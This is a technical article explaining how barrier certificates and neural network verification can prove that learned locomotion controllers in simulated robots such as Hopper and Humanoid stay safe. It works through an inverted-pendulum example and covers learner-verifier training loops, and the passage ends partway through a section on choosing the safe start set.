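# Proving that learned robot controllers stay safe: barrier certificates, neural network verification and simulated locomotion

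## The controller, the simulator and the meaning of "safe"

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function whose existence proves that a controlled machine, once inside a safe region, never leaves it. The function assigns every possible state of the machine a number, which is negative for states the designer forbids and zero or more throughout the safe region. If no single step from inside the region leads out of it, the machine stays in the region, and therefore safe, for as long as it runs. Such proofs are attractive for robots controlled by neural networks because nobody can tell from a trained network's weights what it will do in a situation its training never included.

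Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 as a way to prove that a system is safe without computing every state it can reach. They worked on systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, and they searched for certificates that were polynomials. Versions that use a neural network instead appeared around 2020.

### State, policy and closed loop

A robot's state is the list of numbers that, together with the motor torques, determines how its body moves next. For a legged robot, the list contains positions (the height and tilt of the torso, the angle of each joint) and their velocities. The velocities are necessary because a torso leaning ten degrees forward may be falling or returning upright.

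The policy is the learned controller. It is a neural network, made of layers that each compute weighted sums and then apply a simple nonlinear function. Many times a second, it takes in the state, or an observation containing part of the state, and outputs an action. For the robots discussed here, an action is a set of torques, one for each motorised joint.

Engineers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning. The robot, almost always a simulated one, acts. After each step it receives a reward, a number that the designer has defined to be high for good behaviour, and the training algorithm shifts the network's weights towards whatever collects more of it. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, write the goal in its standard form, as the policy π that maximises

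J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over random starts and random events. That E is where safety gets lost. A policy that falls at once in one run out of a hundred and walks perfectly in the other ninety-nine gives up one per cent of its average reward, and a table of average rewards would hardly show it.

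Once training is over and the weights stay fixed, the robot and its policy form a single system, the closed loop. Curcio and colleagues write it as

xₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, φ stands for the physics, and wₜ is a disturbance such as a push or a sensor error. The policy computes the action from the state, so the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. Reinforcement learning textbooks more often treat the next state as a random draw. Both descriptions can represent the same systems, but with explicit disturbances an engineer can record the sequence of disturbances that led to a failure and replay it.

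Every safety claim in this field is about a closed loop. Retraining the policy, even slightly, changes that loop, so a proof about the old loop may not hold for the new one.

### The simulated robots

Much of the research on learned locomotion runs in MuJoCo (short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact"), a physics engine that computes step by step how jointed bodies move under torques, gravity and contact with the ground. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, the company acquired MuJoCo in October 2021 and open-sourced it in May 2022. MuJoCo finds the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem, which is convenient for simulation but much less convenient for proving properties of the result.

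Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's software library, wraps MuJoCo models into standard tasks. Each task specifies a robot, a reward, a distribution of starting states and a rule for ending the run. Five of these tasks recur throughout the literature on safe locomotion. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, Walker2d has two legs, and HalfCheetah is a running animal seen from the side. All three move only in a vertical plane. Ant, with four legs, and Humanoid, with legs and arms, move in three dimensions. The numbers below come from the *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages of the Gymnasium documentation, for version 5 of the tasks.

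| Task | State (positions + velocities) | Inputs to the policy | Actions | What counts as a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 (6 + 6) | 11 | 3 | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted 0.2 rad (about 11°) or more |
| Walker2d | 18 (9 + 9) | 17 | 6 | torso height not between 0.8 and 2.0 m, or tilt of 1 rad (about 57°) or more |
| HalfCheetah | 18 (9 + 9) | 17 | 6 | nothing; the run never ends early |
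| Ant | 29 (15 + 14) | 105 | 8 | torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 47 (24 + 23) | 348 | 17 | torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

The second and third columns are easy to confuse, and papers do not always make clear which one they quote. For the planar robots the policy receives one number fewer than the state has, because Gymnasium withholds the distance travelled, on which a good gait should not depend. For Ant the count goes the other way: 27 positions and velocities, plus 78 numbers that describe external forces on the body parts. Version 4 of the task left those forces out by default, so the same body then had 27 inputs. Humanoid's 348 inputs include 303 derived quantities such as inertias and forces. A proof about Humanoid has to cover a region in the space of 47 state numbers, while the network inside the loop has 348 inputs. (The positions outnumber the velocities by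 one in Ant and Humanoid because MuJoCo stores the torso's orientation as four numbers, though it can rotate in only three ways.)

What counts as a fall is also a convention. A Hopper that leans twelve degrees counts as fallen, even if it could have straightened up. Ant has no tilt limit, so an Ant counts as healthy even on its back, as long as the centre of its torso stays between 0.2 and 1 metre high. To catch numerical blow-ups, a Hopper run also ends if any state value other than the height and the unobserved distance reaches 100 in absolute value, and an Ant run ends if any state value stops being finite.

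The length of a run and the range of starting states also affect what it means to say that a policy "does not fall". A run lasts 1,000 steps by default, or 8 seconds of simulated time for Hopper and Walker2d, 15 for Humanoid and 50 for Ant and HalfCheetah. The starting states are very close together. Hopper, for example, begins upright at a height of 1.25 metres, with each position and velocity shifted at random by at most 0.005. A perfect record from those starts does not show what the policy does after a hard shove.

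None of these robots exists as hardware. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the models to around 2012, calls them unrealistic compared with real robots, and says that hundreds if not thousands of papers use them. Version 5 lets users load models of real machines instead, but the old models remain the common benchmark.

### A speed limit as a safety rule

In Gymnasium's own tasks, falling and scoring badly mostly go together, because a fall ends the run and the robot stops earning reward. Safety is harder to achieve when the reward encourages the robot to enter forbidden states. Safety Gymnasium, a suite that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and that Ji and colleagues extended in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), includes velocity tasks built for this case. The same robots still earn reward for speed, but each step above a speed limit also incurs a cost of 1, while other steps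 incur none. Speed is measured forward or backward for the planar robots, and in any horizontal direction for Ant and Humanoid.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the developers trained each robot for a million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and set its speed limit at half the top speed it reached. The limits are therefore not based on physical danger. They are 0.74 metres per second for Hopper, 1.41 for Humanoid and 3.21 for HalfCheetah. In the first version of the tasks, they were 0.37 for Hopper and 2.35 for Humanoid, so the forbidden states may differ between two papers on "the Humanoid velocity task".

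Researchers also mean different things by obeying the limit. Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning add up the costs and try to keep the total below a tolerance that the user sets. Curcio and colleagues point out that such methods do not aim at zero violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which uses the Hopper and Swimmer velocity tasks among others, sets the tolerance to 0 for all the algorithms it compares. This is a stricter training target, but the trained policy may still not meet it.

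### Unsafe, irrecoverable and indefinitely safe states

The designer first defines the unsafe set, the states the robot must not enter. For Hopper, these are all states with the torso at or below 0.7 metres or tilted too far. For a velocity task, they are all states with velocity above the limit. The standard HalfCheetah has an empty unsafe set, so a proof that it stays safe would be trivial and worthless.

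Staying out of the unsafe set right now is not enough. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, divide all states into three groups:

- **Unsafe** states are the ones the designer has forbidden.
- **Irrecoverable** states are not forbidden, but from them no choice of actions can prevent a later failure.
- **Indefinitely safe** states are those from which some controller can keep the robot out of trouble for ever.

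Their example of an irrecoverable state is a car approaching an obstacle on a slippery road, too fast for even full braking to stop it in time. For a walking robot, it is a body already tipping too far. A Hopper with its torso tilted at 0.19 radians and still rotating forwards has not fallen, because the limit is 0.2. But one control step lasts 0.008 seconds, so any rotation faster than 1.25 radians per second will take the torso past the limit within that step unless the joint torques slow it. If even the best available torques cannot slow it enough, the state is irrecoverable, even though the robot's current posture would pass every check.

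Such a state can go undetected for more than one step. In free fall, a torso would take about a third of a second, or some forty steps, to drop from Hopper's starting height to 0.7 metres, and a height check alone would detect nothing wrong during that time. Tan and colleagues call a state k-irrecoverable if the robot is certain to enter the unsafe set within k steps whatever it does. They then assume that the smallest such k has a finite upper bound across all irrecoverable states, so that every one of them leads to failure within a known time. They expect this to hold for systems with reasonably capable motors and a sensible choice of unsafe set, but someone has to justify the assumption for each new robot.

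The designer chooses only the unsafe set. The other two groups follow from that choice and from the physics, including the torque limits, and nobody can simply write them down for a robot with a dozen or more state variables. The division does not depend on the policy. A state is indefinitely safe if *some* controller could keep the robot safe from then on, but the trained network may well let the robot fall. The states that a particular policy keeps safe are therefore a subset, possibly a small one, of the indefinitely safe states.

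The goal, for a given policy, is to find a forward invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If such a set contains no unsafe states, it contains no irrecoverable ones either, because a run from an irrecoverable state would eventually reach an unsafe state and so leave the set.

### What a test shows and what a proof shows

To test a controller, an engineer picks a finite number of starting states, simulates a run from each and counts the falls. If there are none, the engineer knows only that those runs were safe. A proof shows that every run from a given set of states is safe in the model, and that set usually contains infinitely many states.

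A policy that falls from one start in 5,000 will get through 1,000 random test runs without falling about four times out of five. More runs help, and statistics can turn a clean record into a precise statement. Curcio and colleagues show, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the probability of drawing a scenario (a starting state together with its disturbances) that leads to a violation is at most ε. This is much better than reporting that no falls were seen, but it doesn't guarantee safety in every scenario. They write that their Humanoid policy never falls regardless of its initial state, but their certificate, with ε and δ both at 1%, allows violations in up to one scenario in a hundred. It also covers only the scenarios that their chosen distribution can produce, and only for the length of a run.

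A proof applies only to the equations used to model the robot and its surroundings. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot may fall even though the theorem is true. Tests in a simulator have the same weakness. Hardware tests remain useful even when there is a proof, partly because they do not depend on the model.

Curcio and colleagues first state the ideal problem, which is to find a policy that respects every constraint in every scenario. They then turn to the statistical version because the ideal problem is undecidable for general nonlinear dynamics with continuous uncertainty, which means no program can determine in every instance even whether such a policy exists. It may still be possible to prove a particular policy safe on a particular robot, but because of this undecidability, a method may run out of time or give up on a controller that is in fact safe.

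Simulation cannot provide such a proof either, because it can only cover a finite number of steps. Barrier certificates avoid this problem by replacing the requirement on endless runs with a condition on a single step that must hold from every state in a region.

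## How a barrier certificate proves safety

A barrier certificate is a function h of the robot's state. The central condition is an inequality between h's value at a state and h's rate of change there, so it can be checked without simulation. The whole proof fits on a page for a robot that only has to stand still and has a two-neuron policy.

### A standing robot with a two-neuron policy

Suppose a robot stands on both feet and sways only forwards and backwards. Roboticists often replace such a robot with a linear inverted pendulum, which is a single mass held at constant height on a massless leg. Let c be the horizontal position of the mass, measured from the middle of the feet, and v its velocity. The robot controls p, the point under its feet where the force from the ground effectively acts. Pressing down with the toes moves p forwards, which pushes the body backwards:

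dv/dt = ω²(c − p), with ω = √(gravity / height)

This example uses ω = 3 per second, which corresponds to a centre-of-mass height of about 1.1 metres, and feet that extend 0.1 metres either way, so p must stay within ±0.1. Real humanoids have similar proportions. *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) reports that the robot Valkyrie's centre of mass is 1.1 metres high and 0.13 metres from the front or back edge of its support.

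Position and velocity combine into one number that matters more than either:

ξ = c + v/ω, and therefore dξ/dt = ω(ξ − p)

This is the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. According to *Dynamic Walking* (2020), Pratt and Hof introduced it independently, Hof under the name "extrapolated center of mass". Many robotics papers call it the divergent component of motion because, by the equation, if p is behind ξ, ξ moves forwards, and it moves faster the further it gets. The body obeys dc/dt = ω(ξ − c), so it always moves towards ξ. *Biped Stabilization by Linear Feedback of the Variable-Height Inverted Pendulum Model* (2019) concludes that controlling ξ is enough to control the body, so the example can treat ξ as the whole state.

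The policy is

π(ξ) = −0.1 + ReLU(1.5ξ + 0.1) − ReLU(1.5ξ − 0.1)

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For ξ between −0.067 and 0.067 the two neurons together output p = 1.5ξ, which puts the pressure somewhat beyond the capture point and so pushes it back. Further out, the output stays at 0.1 or −0.1, the end of the foot. Nobody trained this network, but it has the same structure as a trained one. Suppose the designer counts the robot as fallen once ξ is 0.2 metres or more from the middle, and starts every run within 0.05 metres of it.

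### The conditions and the proof

A function h is a barrier certificate for a given policy if it satisfies three conditions:

1. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x.
2. h(x) ≥ 0 at every start state.
3. At every state with h(x) ≥ 0, the closed loop gives dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), for some fixed α > 0.

The derivative in condition 3 is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. By the chain rule, it is the gradient of h multiplied by the velocity of the state, so nobody has to solve the equations of motion. In discrete time, where the policy acts once per step, condition 3 becomes

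h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(state), with 0 < α ≤ 1

The continuous-time proof starts by multiplying h by e^(αt). The derivative of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), and condition 3 keeps it from being negative while the robot is in the region h ≥ 0. The product therefore never decreases, which gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0)

If h is positive at the start, the right-hand side is positive at every later time. The robot may keep approaching the edge of the region but cannot reach it.

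A start exactly on the edge, where h = 0, needs a separate argument. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: the region is forward invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of its edge. The theorem also requires the gradient of h to be non-zero along the edge. To see why, take a point moving to the right at constant speed and let h = −x³. The region is x ≤ 0, and dh/dt is exactly 0 at the edge, yet the point moves straight out. (The closed loop must also be free of sudden jumps in velocity, so that each start leads to a single run. A ReLU policy adds no such jumps, but a foot hitting the ground does.)

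The proof is shorter in discrete time and requires no gradient or smoothness. If h(x₀) ≥ 0, then h(x₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(x₀) ≥ 0, so x₁ is also in the region and the same inequality applies to the next step. After t steps, h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x₀), which is never negative.

For the standing robot, take h = 0.0064 − ξ², so that the region h ≥ 0 consists of all states with ξ within ±0.08. A fallen robot has h ≤ −0.0336 and a starting robot has h ≥ 0.0039, which settles the first two conditions. For the third,

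dh/dt = −2ξ · dξ/dt = 6ξ(p − ξ)

At ξ = 0.08 the policy outputs −0.1 + 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.1. So dh/dt = 6 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0096, which is positive, and the robot is moving back inside. In the middle section, where p = 1.5ξ, dh/dt = 3ξ². Between 0.067 and 0.08 it is 6ξ(0.1 − ξ), which is also positive. The negative side is a mirror image, so this completes the proof. A network with thousands of neurons has far too many cases to check by hand, so a verifier has to check them.

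This proof assumes that the policy reacts instantly. If it acts every 0.02 seconds and holds p fixed in between, the next state is p + (ξ − p)e^0.06. The robot then moves from 0.08 to 0.0788, and ξ also gets closer to zero from every other state in the region, so the discrete condition holds too. But with the same policy and the same h, acting only every 0.7 seconds changes the closed loop, and a robot starting at 0.05 overshoots to −0.129, which is outside the region and too far out for any pressure point to bring it back.

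If the closed loop includes disturbances, condition 3 must hold for every disturbance the designer allows. This works when the disturbances have a known limit. If they are random and have no limit, one can usually prove at most a bound on the probability of failure.

### What α does

Older versions of the method required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the region, often written with the opposite sign as a function B = −h that must not rise. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) points out that this condition also makes every smaller region h ≥ constant invariant. A standing robot at ξ = 0.02 could then never sway to 0.03, although both states are safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) calls this too restrictive in the interior of the region and relaxes the condition to dh/dt ≥ −αh. This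 lets h fall quickly deep inside the region, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge, and h may not fall at all at the edge.

The choice of α affects which pressure points the inequality permits. At ξ = 0.04, where h = 0.0048, the condition is p ≥ 0.04 − 0.02α. With α = 0, the robot must immediately put its pressure at or beyond the capture point. With α = 2, it can leave the pressure in the middle of the foot and let the body drift for a while. With α = 7, any pressure point is acceptable. At ξ = 0.08, however, the condition is p ≥ 0.08 for every α.

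When the policy is fixed, α affects only the proof. Any value that satisfies the inequality proves that the robot never leaves the region. The two-neuron policy satisfies it for every α, since dh/dt is never negative. α also affects the robot's behaviour when an engineer uses the inequality to restrict the robot's actions, because a small α forces an early correction and a large α allows the robot to approach the edge fast.

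Any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero can replace the term αh. The linear form is the most common choice, according to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026). The general condition is not very restrictive, because Ames and colleagues prove that if a closed and bounded region is forward invariant, its h satisfies the condition for some function of this kind. If h is strictly rising everywhere on the region's edge, a linear function is enough. These results don't help to find the region.

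The condition also brings the robot back from slightly outside the region. There, h is negative, so −αh is positive and h has to rise. If someone pushes the standing robot to ξ = 0.09, the policy puts the pressure at 0.1, and the capture point is back within 0.08 after 0.23 seconds.

### Why no certificate reaches beyond 0.1 metres

The pendulum's certified region cannot include states where ξ exceeds 0.1, because even the best pressure point, p = 0.1, is then behind the capture point. In those states, dξ/dt is at least 3(ξ − 0.1), so the distance beyond 0.1 grows at least as fast as e^(3t). A robot at ξ = 0.11 therefore reaches 0.2, where it counts as fallen, within 0.77 seconds under any policy.

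Suppose some certificate had h ≥ 0 at ξ = 0.11. By the invariance proof, h would never fall below 0, but within 0.77 seconds the robot would be in an unsafe state, where h is negative. So no such certificate exists, whether h is a polynomial or a large neural network. In Tan and colleagues' classification, the states between 0.1 and 0.2 are irrecoverable and those up to 0.1 are indefinitely safe. *Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid* (2023) uses the same bound for human balance, which it treats as recoverable while ξ lies between the two ends of the foot.

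The function h = 0.01 − ξ² is a valid certificate for the two-neuron policy and covers the whole region up to that limit, |ξ| = 0.1. But at the edge of the region dh/dt is 0, because p = 0.1 can only just hold the capture point still. If the real foot were a millimetre shorter than the model's, a robot at the edge would fall. At ξ = 0.08 the capture point returns at 0.06 metres per second, which leaves room for some error, so it may be better to certify only the region up to |ξ| = 0.08, which is a fifth smaller.

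The limit applies to the pendulum with its feet fixed, but a real robot can also recover its balance by bending its knees, swinging its arms or taking a step. The pendulum model rules out the knee and arm movements because it assumes a constant height of the centre of mass and constant angular momentum around it (*Koopman DCM*, 2026). *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) calls a state N-step capturable if the robot can come to a stop from it within N steps. A certificate for a robot that steps could therefore cover more states, but its proof would have to include every foot placement and the impact that follows.

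### A safe action may exist without the policy taking it

Most of the recent literature concerns control barrier functions (CBFs) rather than barrier certificates for a fixed policy. A CBF still has to be negative on the unsafe set, but condition 3 changes to

sup over allowed actions u of dh/dt(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

The supremum, written sup, is the highest value that any allowed action can achieve or get arbitrarily close to. In discrete time, the highest achievable h(next state) must be at least (1 − α)h(state). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on verification software, gives both versions of the condition. The policy π(x) appears in the inequality for a fixed controller but not in the CBF version. According to the tutorial, when the action enters the dynamics linearly, as is common, the best action is always at a corner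 of the allowed set. For the standing robot, only p = 0.1 and p = −0.1 need checking. The better of the two gives dh/dt = 6|ξ|(0.1 − |ξ|), which is never negative within the region, so h = 0.0064 − ξ² is a CBF.

It remains a CBF if the policy is bad. Change the two weights of 1.5 to 0.9, so that the network puts its pressure slightly short of the capture point:

π(ξ) = −0.1 + ReLU(0.9ξ + 0.1) − ReLU(0.9ξ − 0.1)

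Now dξ/dt = 0.3ξ over most of the range, and the robot drifts outwards slowly. From ξ = 0.01 it passes the point of no return at 0.1 after 7.7 seconds and counts as fallen after about 8.8. A test with runs of 8 seconds, the default length for Hopper and Walker2d, would record no falls from any start within 0.01 metres of the middle. The closed-loop condition exposes the problem, because at ξ = 0.08 the policy outputs only p = 0.072 and dh/dt is −0.0038. The CBF condition still holds there, because the pressure point that would save the robot is available, even though the policy doesn't use it.

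*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) defines a region as control invariant if, from every state in it, there is some control signal that keeps the robot inside. A verified neural control barrier function proves that a region has this property. This is useful to know about the robot and its motors, but it doesn't show that the trained policy will choose those control signals.

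One way to prove something about the policy is to verify the closed-loop inequality, with π(x) as the action, for every state in the region. Another is to add a safety filter. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues describe a filter that chooses the action closest to the policy's own that still satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh. For the drifting robot at ξ = 0.08, it would raise p from 0.072 to 0.08. With α = 1 the filter starts intervening at about ξ = 0.063, and with α = 3 only at 0.073. The guarantee then covers the policy and filter together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the filter.

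Some uses of a CBF give neither guarantee. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid to push and pull heavy objects. During training, a CBF built on the capture point corrects the commands of a teacher policy, and the reward penalises the size of the correction. The final policy runs without a filter. This training may well improve balance, but no inequality constrains the final policy's actions, so proving its safety would still require checking the closed loop.

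Whether a function is a CBF also depends on which actions are allowed. If p could take any value, h = 0.0361 − ξ² would also be a CBF, and the certified region would extend 0.19 metres either way from the middle of the foot, although the foot itself extends only 0.1 metres. Vertovec and colleagues include bounds on the actions in their definition. If a paper's definition omits these bounds, the verified region may include states from which the real motors could not keep the robot safe.

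### The empty certificate

The constant function h = −1 satisfies conditions 1 and 3 but certifies no state as safe. It is negative on the unsafe set, as condition 1 requires, and condition 3 applies only where h ≥ 0, which is nowhere. A verifier that checks only these two conditions would therefore accept it.

A barrier certificate can't have an empty safe region, because condition 2 requires h ≥ 0 at the start states. Many definitions of a CBF lack this condition, including the one by Tan and colleagues, who call a CBF with an empty region trivial. They therefore measure two quantities for each learned function: validity, the fraction of sampled states where the conditions hold, and coverage, the fraction that it declares safe. On CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, validity and coverage tended to move in opposite directions during training. A plain network ended with an average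 validity of 0.48 and a coverage of 0.77. Limiting the network's output to the range that the true function can take raised validity to 0.75 and lowered coverage to 0.48. This can happen because condition 3 can fail in fewer places when a function declares fewer states safe.

A region can also be very small. For the standing robot, h = 10⁻⁸ − ξ² is a valid certificate for all states within a tenth of a millimetre of the middle. It would even satisfy condition 2 if the start set were that small. Saying that a certificate is verified therefore means little unless the authors also report the size of the region and what they compare it with. The region of ±0.08 covers 80% of the states from which the pendulum can recover, but only 40% of the states the designer allows. For a walking robot, the first percentage is unknown because nobody knows exactly which states are recoverable.

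### Limits on position

The simplest candidate for h is the safety rule itself. Suppose there is a shelf in front of the robot, and the body must not move more than 0.05 metres forwards. Then h = 0.05 − c, and its derivative is dh/dt = −v, which does not depend on p. At that limit, any forward velocity violates condition 3 whatever action the controller takes, because pressure under the foot changes the body's acceleration and needs time to change its velocity.

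The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. Here it is 2, because the action p first appears in the second derivative, 9(p − c). Ames and colleagues explain that, when the relative degree is above 1, either all actions at a given state satisfy the CBF condition or none do. For example, a body at c = 0.04 moving forwards at 0.12 metres per second is not touching the shelf, but even with the pressure at the tip of the foot it swings out to 0.055 before turning back. The body can no longer avoid the shelf, yet its state counts as safe under the rule h = 0.05 − c.

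The usual remedy is to build a new function that includes the velocity:

h₁ = dh/dt + α₁h = −v + α₁(0.05 − c)

As long as h₁ ≥ 0, dh/dt ≥ −α₁h, which is condition 3 for the original h. So if both functions start at or above zero and h₁ stays there, the body never touches the shelf. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues extend the construction to any relative degree by repeating it, one derivative at a time. With α₁ = 3 the new function is

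h₁ = 3(0.05 − c − v/3) = 3(0.05 − ξ)

which is a limit on the capture point. Its derivative, 9(p − ξ), contains the action. At ξ = 0.05 the original two-neuron policy outputs p = 0.075, so h₁ rises and the robot stays clear of the shelf. (It would also stay clear by falling over backwards, so the standing certificate is still necessary.)

The construction does not account for limits on the actions. If the shelf were 0.15 metres away, the same steps would give h₁ = 3(0.15 − ξ), and holding that edge would require a pressure point at 0.15, beyond the tip of the foot. In 2016 Ames and colleagues described how to design CBFs with both a high relative degree and limited actions as an open question. In this example the answer is to keep ξ within ±0.1 as well, but knowing that requires a full understanding of the pendulum.

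Most safety rules for robots have this problem, including the rules for a fall in the Gymnasium tasks. Torso height and tilt are positions, which the motors affect only through acceleration. The problem remains in discrete time. During one of Hopper's 0.008-second control steps, an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared moves the torso only about 0.3 millimetres, so the action has very little effect on the next height. The speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium are easier in this respect because the motors act on velocity directly. Textbooks give the right combination of position and velocity for the pendulum, but nobody has written one down for Hopper, which has twelve state variables and a foot that leaves the ground. This is a good reason to let a neural network learn h.

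## How a neural network learns a certificate

A neural certificate is a network that takes a state and outputs the number h. Its weights start random, so at first the three conditions for a barrier certificate fail over much of the state space. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the conditions fail at a set of sampled states.

### The loss

The usual loss has one term for each condition:

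L = Σ ReLU(ε₁ − h(x)), over sampled start states
  + Σ ReLU(ε₂ + h(x)), over sampled unsafe states
  + Σ ReLU(ε₃ − αh(x) − dh/dt), over sampled states with h(x) ≥ 0

Each sample adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to how much it violates its condition, or nothing if it satisfies the condition. The tolerances ε are small non-negative numbers that set the margin by which each condition must hold. For example, the standing robot's bad policy has weights of 0.9, which let the robot drift outwards. At ξ = 0.08, h = 0.0064 − ξ² is zero and dh/dt is −0.0038, so with ε₃ = 0 this sample adds 0.0038 to the loss.

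Computing dh/dt requires the robot's equations of motion. Someone who has only a simulator can run it for one step from each sampled state and use the discrete-time condition instead. Neither method needs complete runs, so the samples can lie anywhere in the state space, including states that a competent policy rarely visits.

### What happens between the samples

Zero loss means that the conditions hold at the samples. It proves nothing about the states between them, and a small change to the standing robot shows why. Suppose an engineer samples its state every centimetre, at ±0.005, ±0.015 and so on. Suppose also that the good policy, with weights of 1.5, has three extra neurons that subtract

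(50/3) · [ReLU(ξ − 0.077) − 2 ReLU(ξ − 0.08) + ReLU(ξ − 0.083)]

from its output. This expression is zero everywhere except between 0.077 and 0.083, so the policy's output at the nearest samples, 0.075 and 0.085, does not change and the loss stays at zero. But at ξ = 0.08 the pressure point drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the capture point moves outwards at 0.09 metres per second. A robot that starts at 0.079 leaves the region that h declares safe.

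Samples can prove the condition at the states between them if there is a known limit on how fast it changes. The condition is that g = dh/dt + αh must not be negative. If g changes by at most K per metre (K is called a Lipschitz constant) and is at least m at a sample, it cannot be negative within m/K of that sample. For the policy without the extra neurons and with α = 1, g is at least 0.0064 and K is 0.52, so each sample covers 12 millimetres on either side. Seven evenly spaced samples then prove condition 3 for the whole region of ±0.08 metres. The extra neurons raise K to almost 9, so a sample where g is 0.0064 covers only 0.7 millimetres on either side.

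In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) call this kind of argument probably the most popular way to get a guarantee from samples in a single pass. Its main weakness is that it needs dense samples everywhere. A grid with seven points per dimension would need about 14 billion samples to cover Hopper's twelve state variables.

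### Train, check and retrain

The alternative is to let a verifier search for the gaps. The verifier is a program that examines whole regions of states at once, and it works together with the training program in a loop:

1. The learner trains h until the loss on the current samples is zero.
2. The verifier looks for any state in the region that violates a condition.
3. If the verifier proves that there is none, h is a certificate and the loop ends.
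4. If the verifier finds such a state, the state joins the samples and the learner trains again.

Strong and colleagues credit versions of this loop to Peruffo and colleagues (2021) and Edwards and colleagues (2024), who used solvers for logical formulas as verifiers.

For the standing robot with the extra neurons, the verifier might return ξ = 0.08, where dh/dt is −0.0144. The policy is fixed, so training has to change h. Training could shrink the region to ±0.075, where the policy works as before, and the next check would succeed. The certificate would then cover fewer states than the original.

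If the verifier is correct, the guarantee depends only on the last check, not on how the learner arrived at h or how good its samples were. However, the loop may never reach a successful check. Each repair can cause a new violation elsewhere, and the network may be too small to represent any valid certificate. The verifier can also stop without an answer. For some policies, no suitable certificate exists. The drifting robot, for example, eventually falls from every start except the exact middle, so no certificate can cover all starts within 0.05 metres of the middle.

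### Training the policy along with the certificate

If no certificate exists for a policy, training can change the policy as well. The third term of the loss contains dh/dt, which depends on the policy's action, so the same gradient step can adjust the weights of both networks. For the drifting robot at ξ = 0.08, dh/dt = 0.0384(w − 1), where w is the policy's weight. Increasing w from 0.9 lowers the loss. With a tolerance of 0.005, the penalty at that sample reaches zero at about w = 1.13, by which point the robot has stopped drifting.

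*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to train both networks this way and then check the result formally. Its running example is a car that moves at constant speed and steers along a straight line. The car's state is its distance from the line and its heading error. It starts within 1 unit of the line and must stay within 5, with a heading error of at most 90 degrees. The policy had one hidden layer of 5 neurons, and the certificate had one of 10. The samples for the third term came from a grid of 256 by 256 states. Zhao and colleagues required h to rise only at the edge of the region, so this term used only samples where h was close to zero.

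The first pair of networks, trained with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ at zero, failed the check. After further training with ε₃ at 0.01, the pair passed. A check could fail even when all the conditions held, because the verifier replaced the certificate's curved activation function with straight pieces plus an error bound, and the error alone could be too large for a proof. Zhao and colleagues therefore responded to failures by raising the tolerances, instead of adding counterexamples to the samples as in the loop above.

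Raising ε₃ does not always help. The rate dh/dt is the length of h's gradient times the speed of the state times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the state's velocity. If the state moves fast, dh/dt can be large even when that angle is just under 90 degrees. A small error in the gradient's direction is then enough to change the sign of dh/dt. Zhao and colleagues added a loss term for the cosine to make the state cross into the region at a clear angle to its boundary.

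The verified policy kept the car within its limits but left it far from the line, because the three conditions don't reward good driving. Adding loss terms for settling on the line fixed this. Zhao and colleagues also verified policies for a pendulum, an oscillator and a bicycle, which has three state variables.

A more recent method from Strong and colleagues needs no separate check. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a sampled state at each corner, and makes h linear on each triangle. A ReLU network can represent the same functions. At every corner the condition must hold with a margin that depends on the slope of h, the size of the triangle and a Lipschitz constant for the robot's dynamics. This margin ensures that the condition also holds throughout the triangle, so any solution to the optimisation problem is a proven certificate.

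The method needs no equations of motion, only sampled single steps and a valid Lipschitz constant. If the constant is estimated from data and the estimate is too low, the proof is wrong. The margin also rules out any region where some state on the edge stays on the edge, such as the standing robot's largest region, ±0.1. Strong and colleagues tested systems with two state variables. They report that the usual way of building the triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although a recent alternative can handle up to 17.

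### Deciding which states to call safe

The first term of the loss requires a set of states that h must classify as safe. The start set is the natural choice, but Hopper's is tiny, and a certificate that covers little more than that is useless once a push moves the robot outside the covered states.

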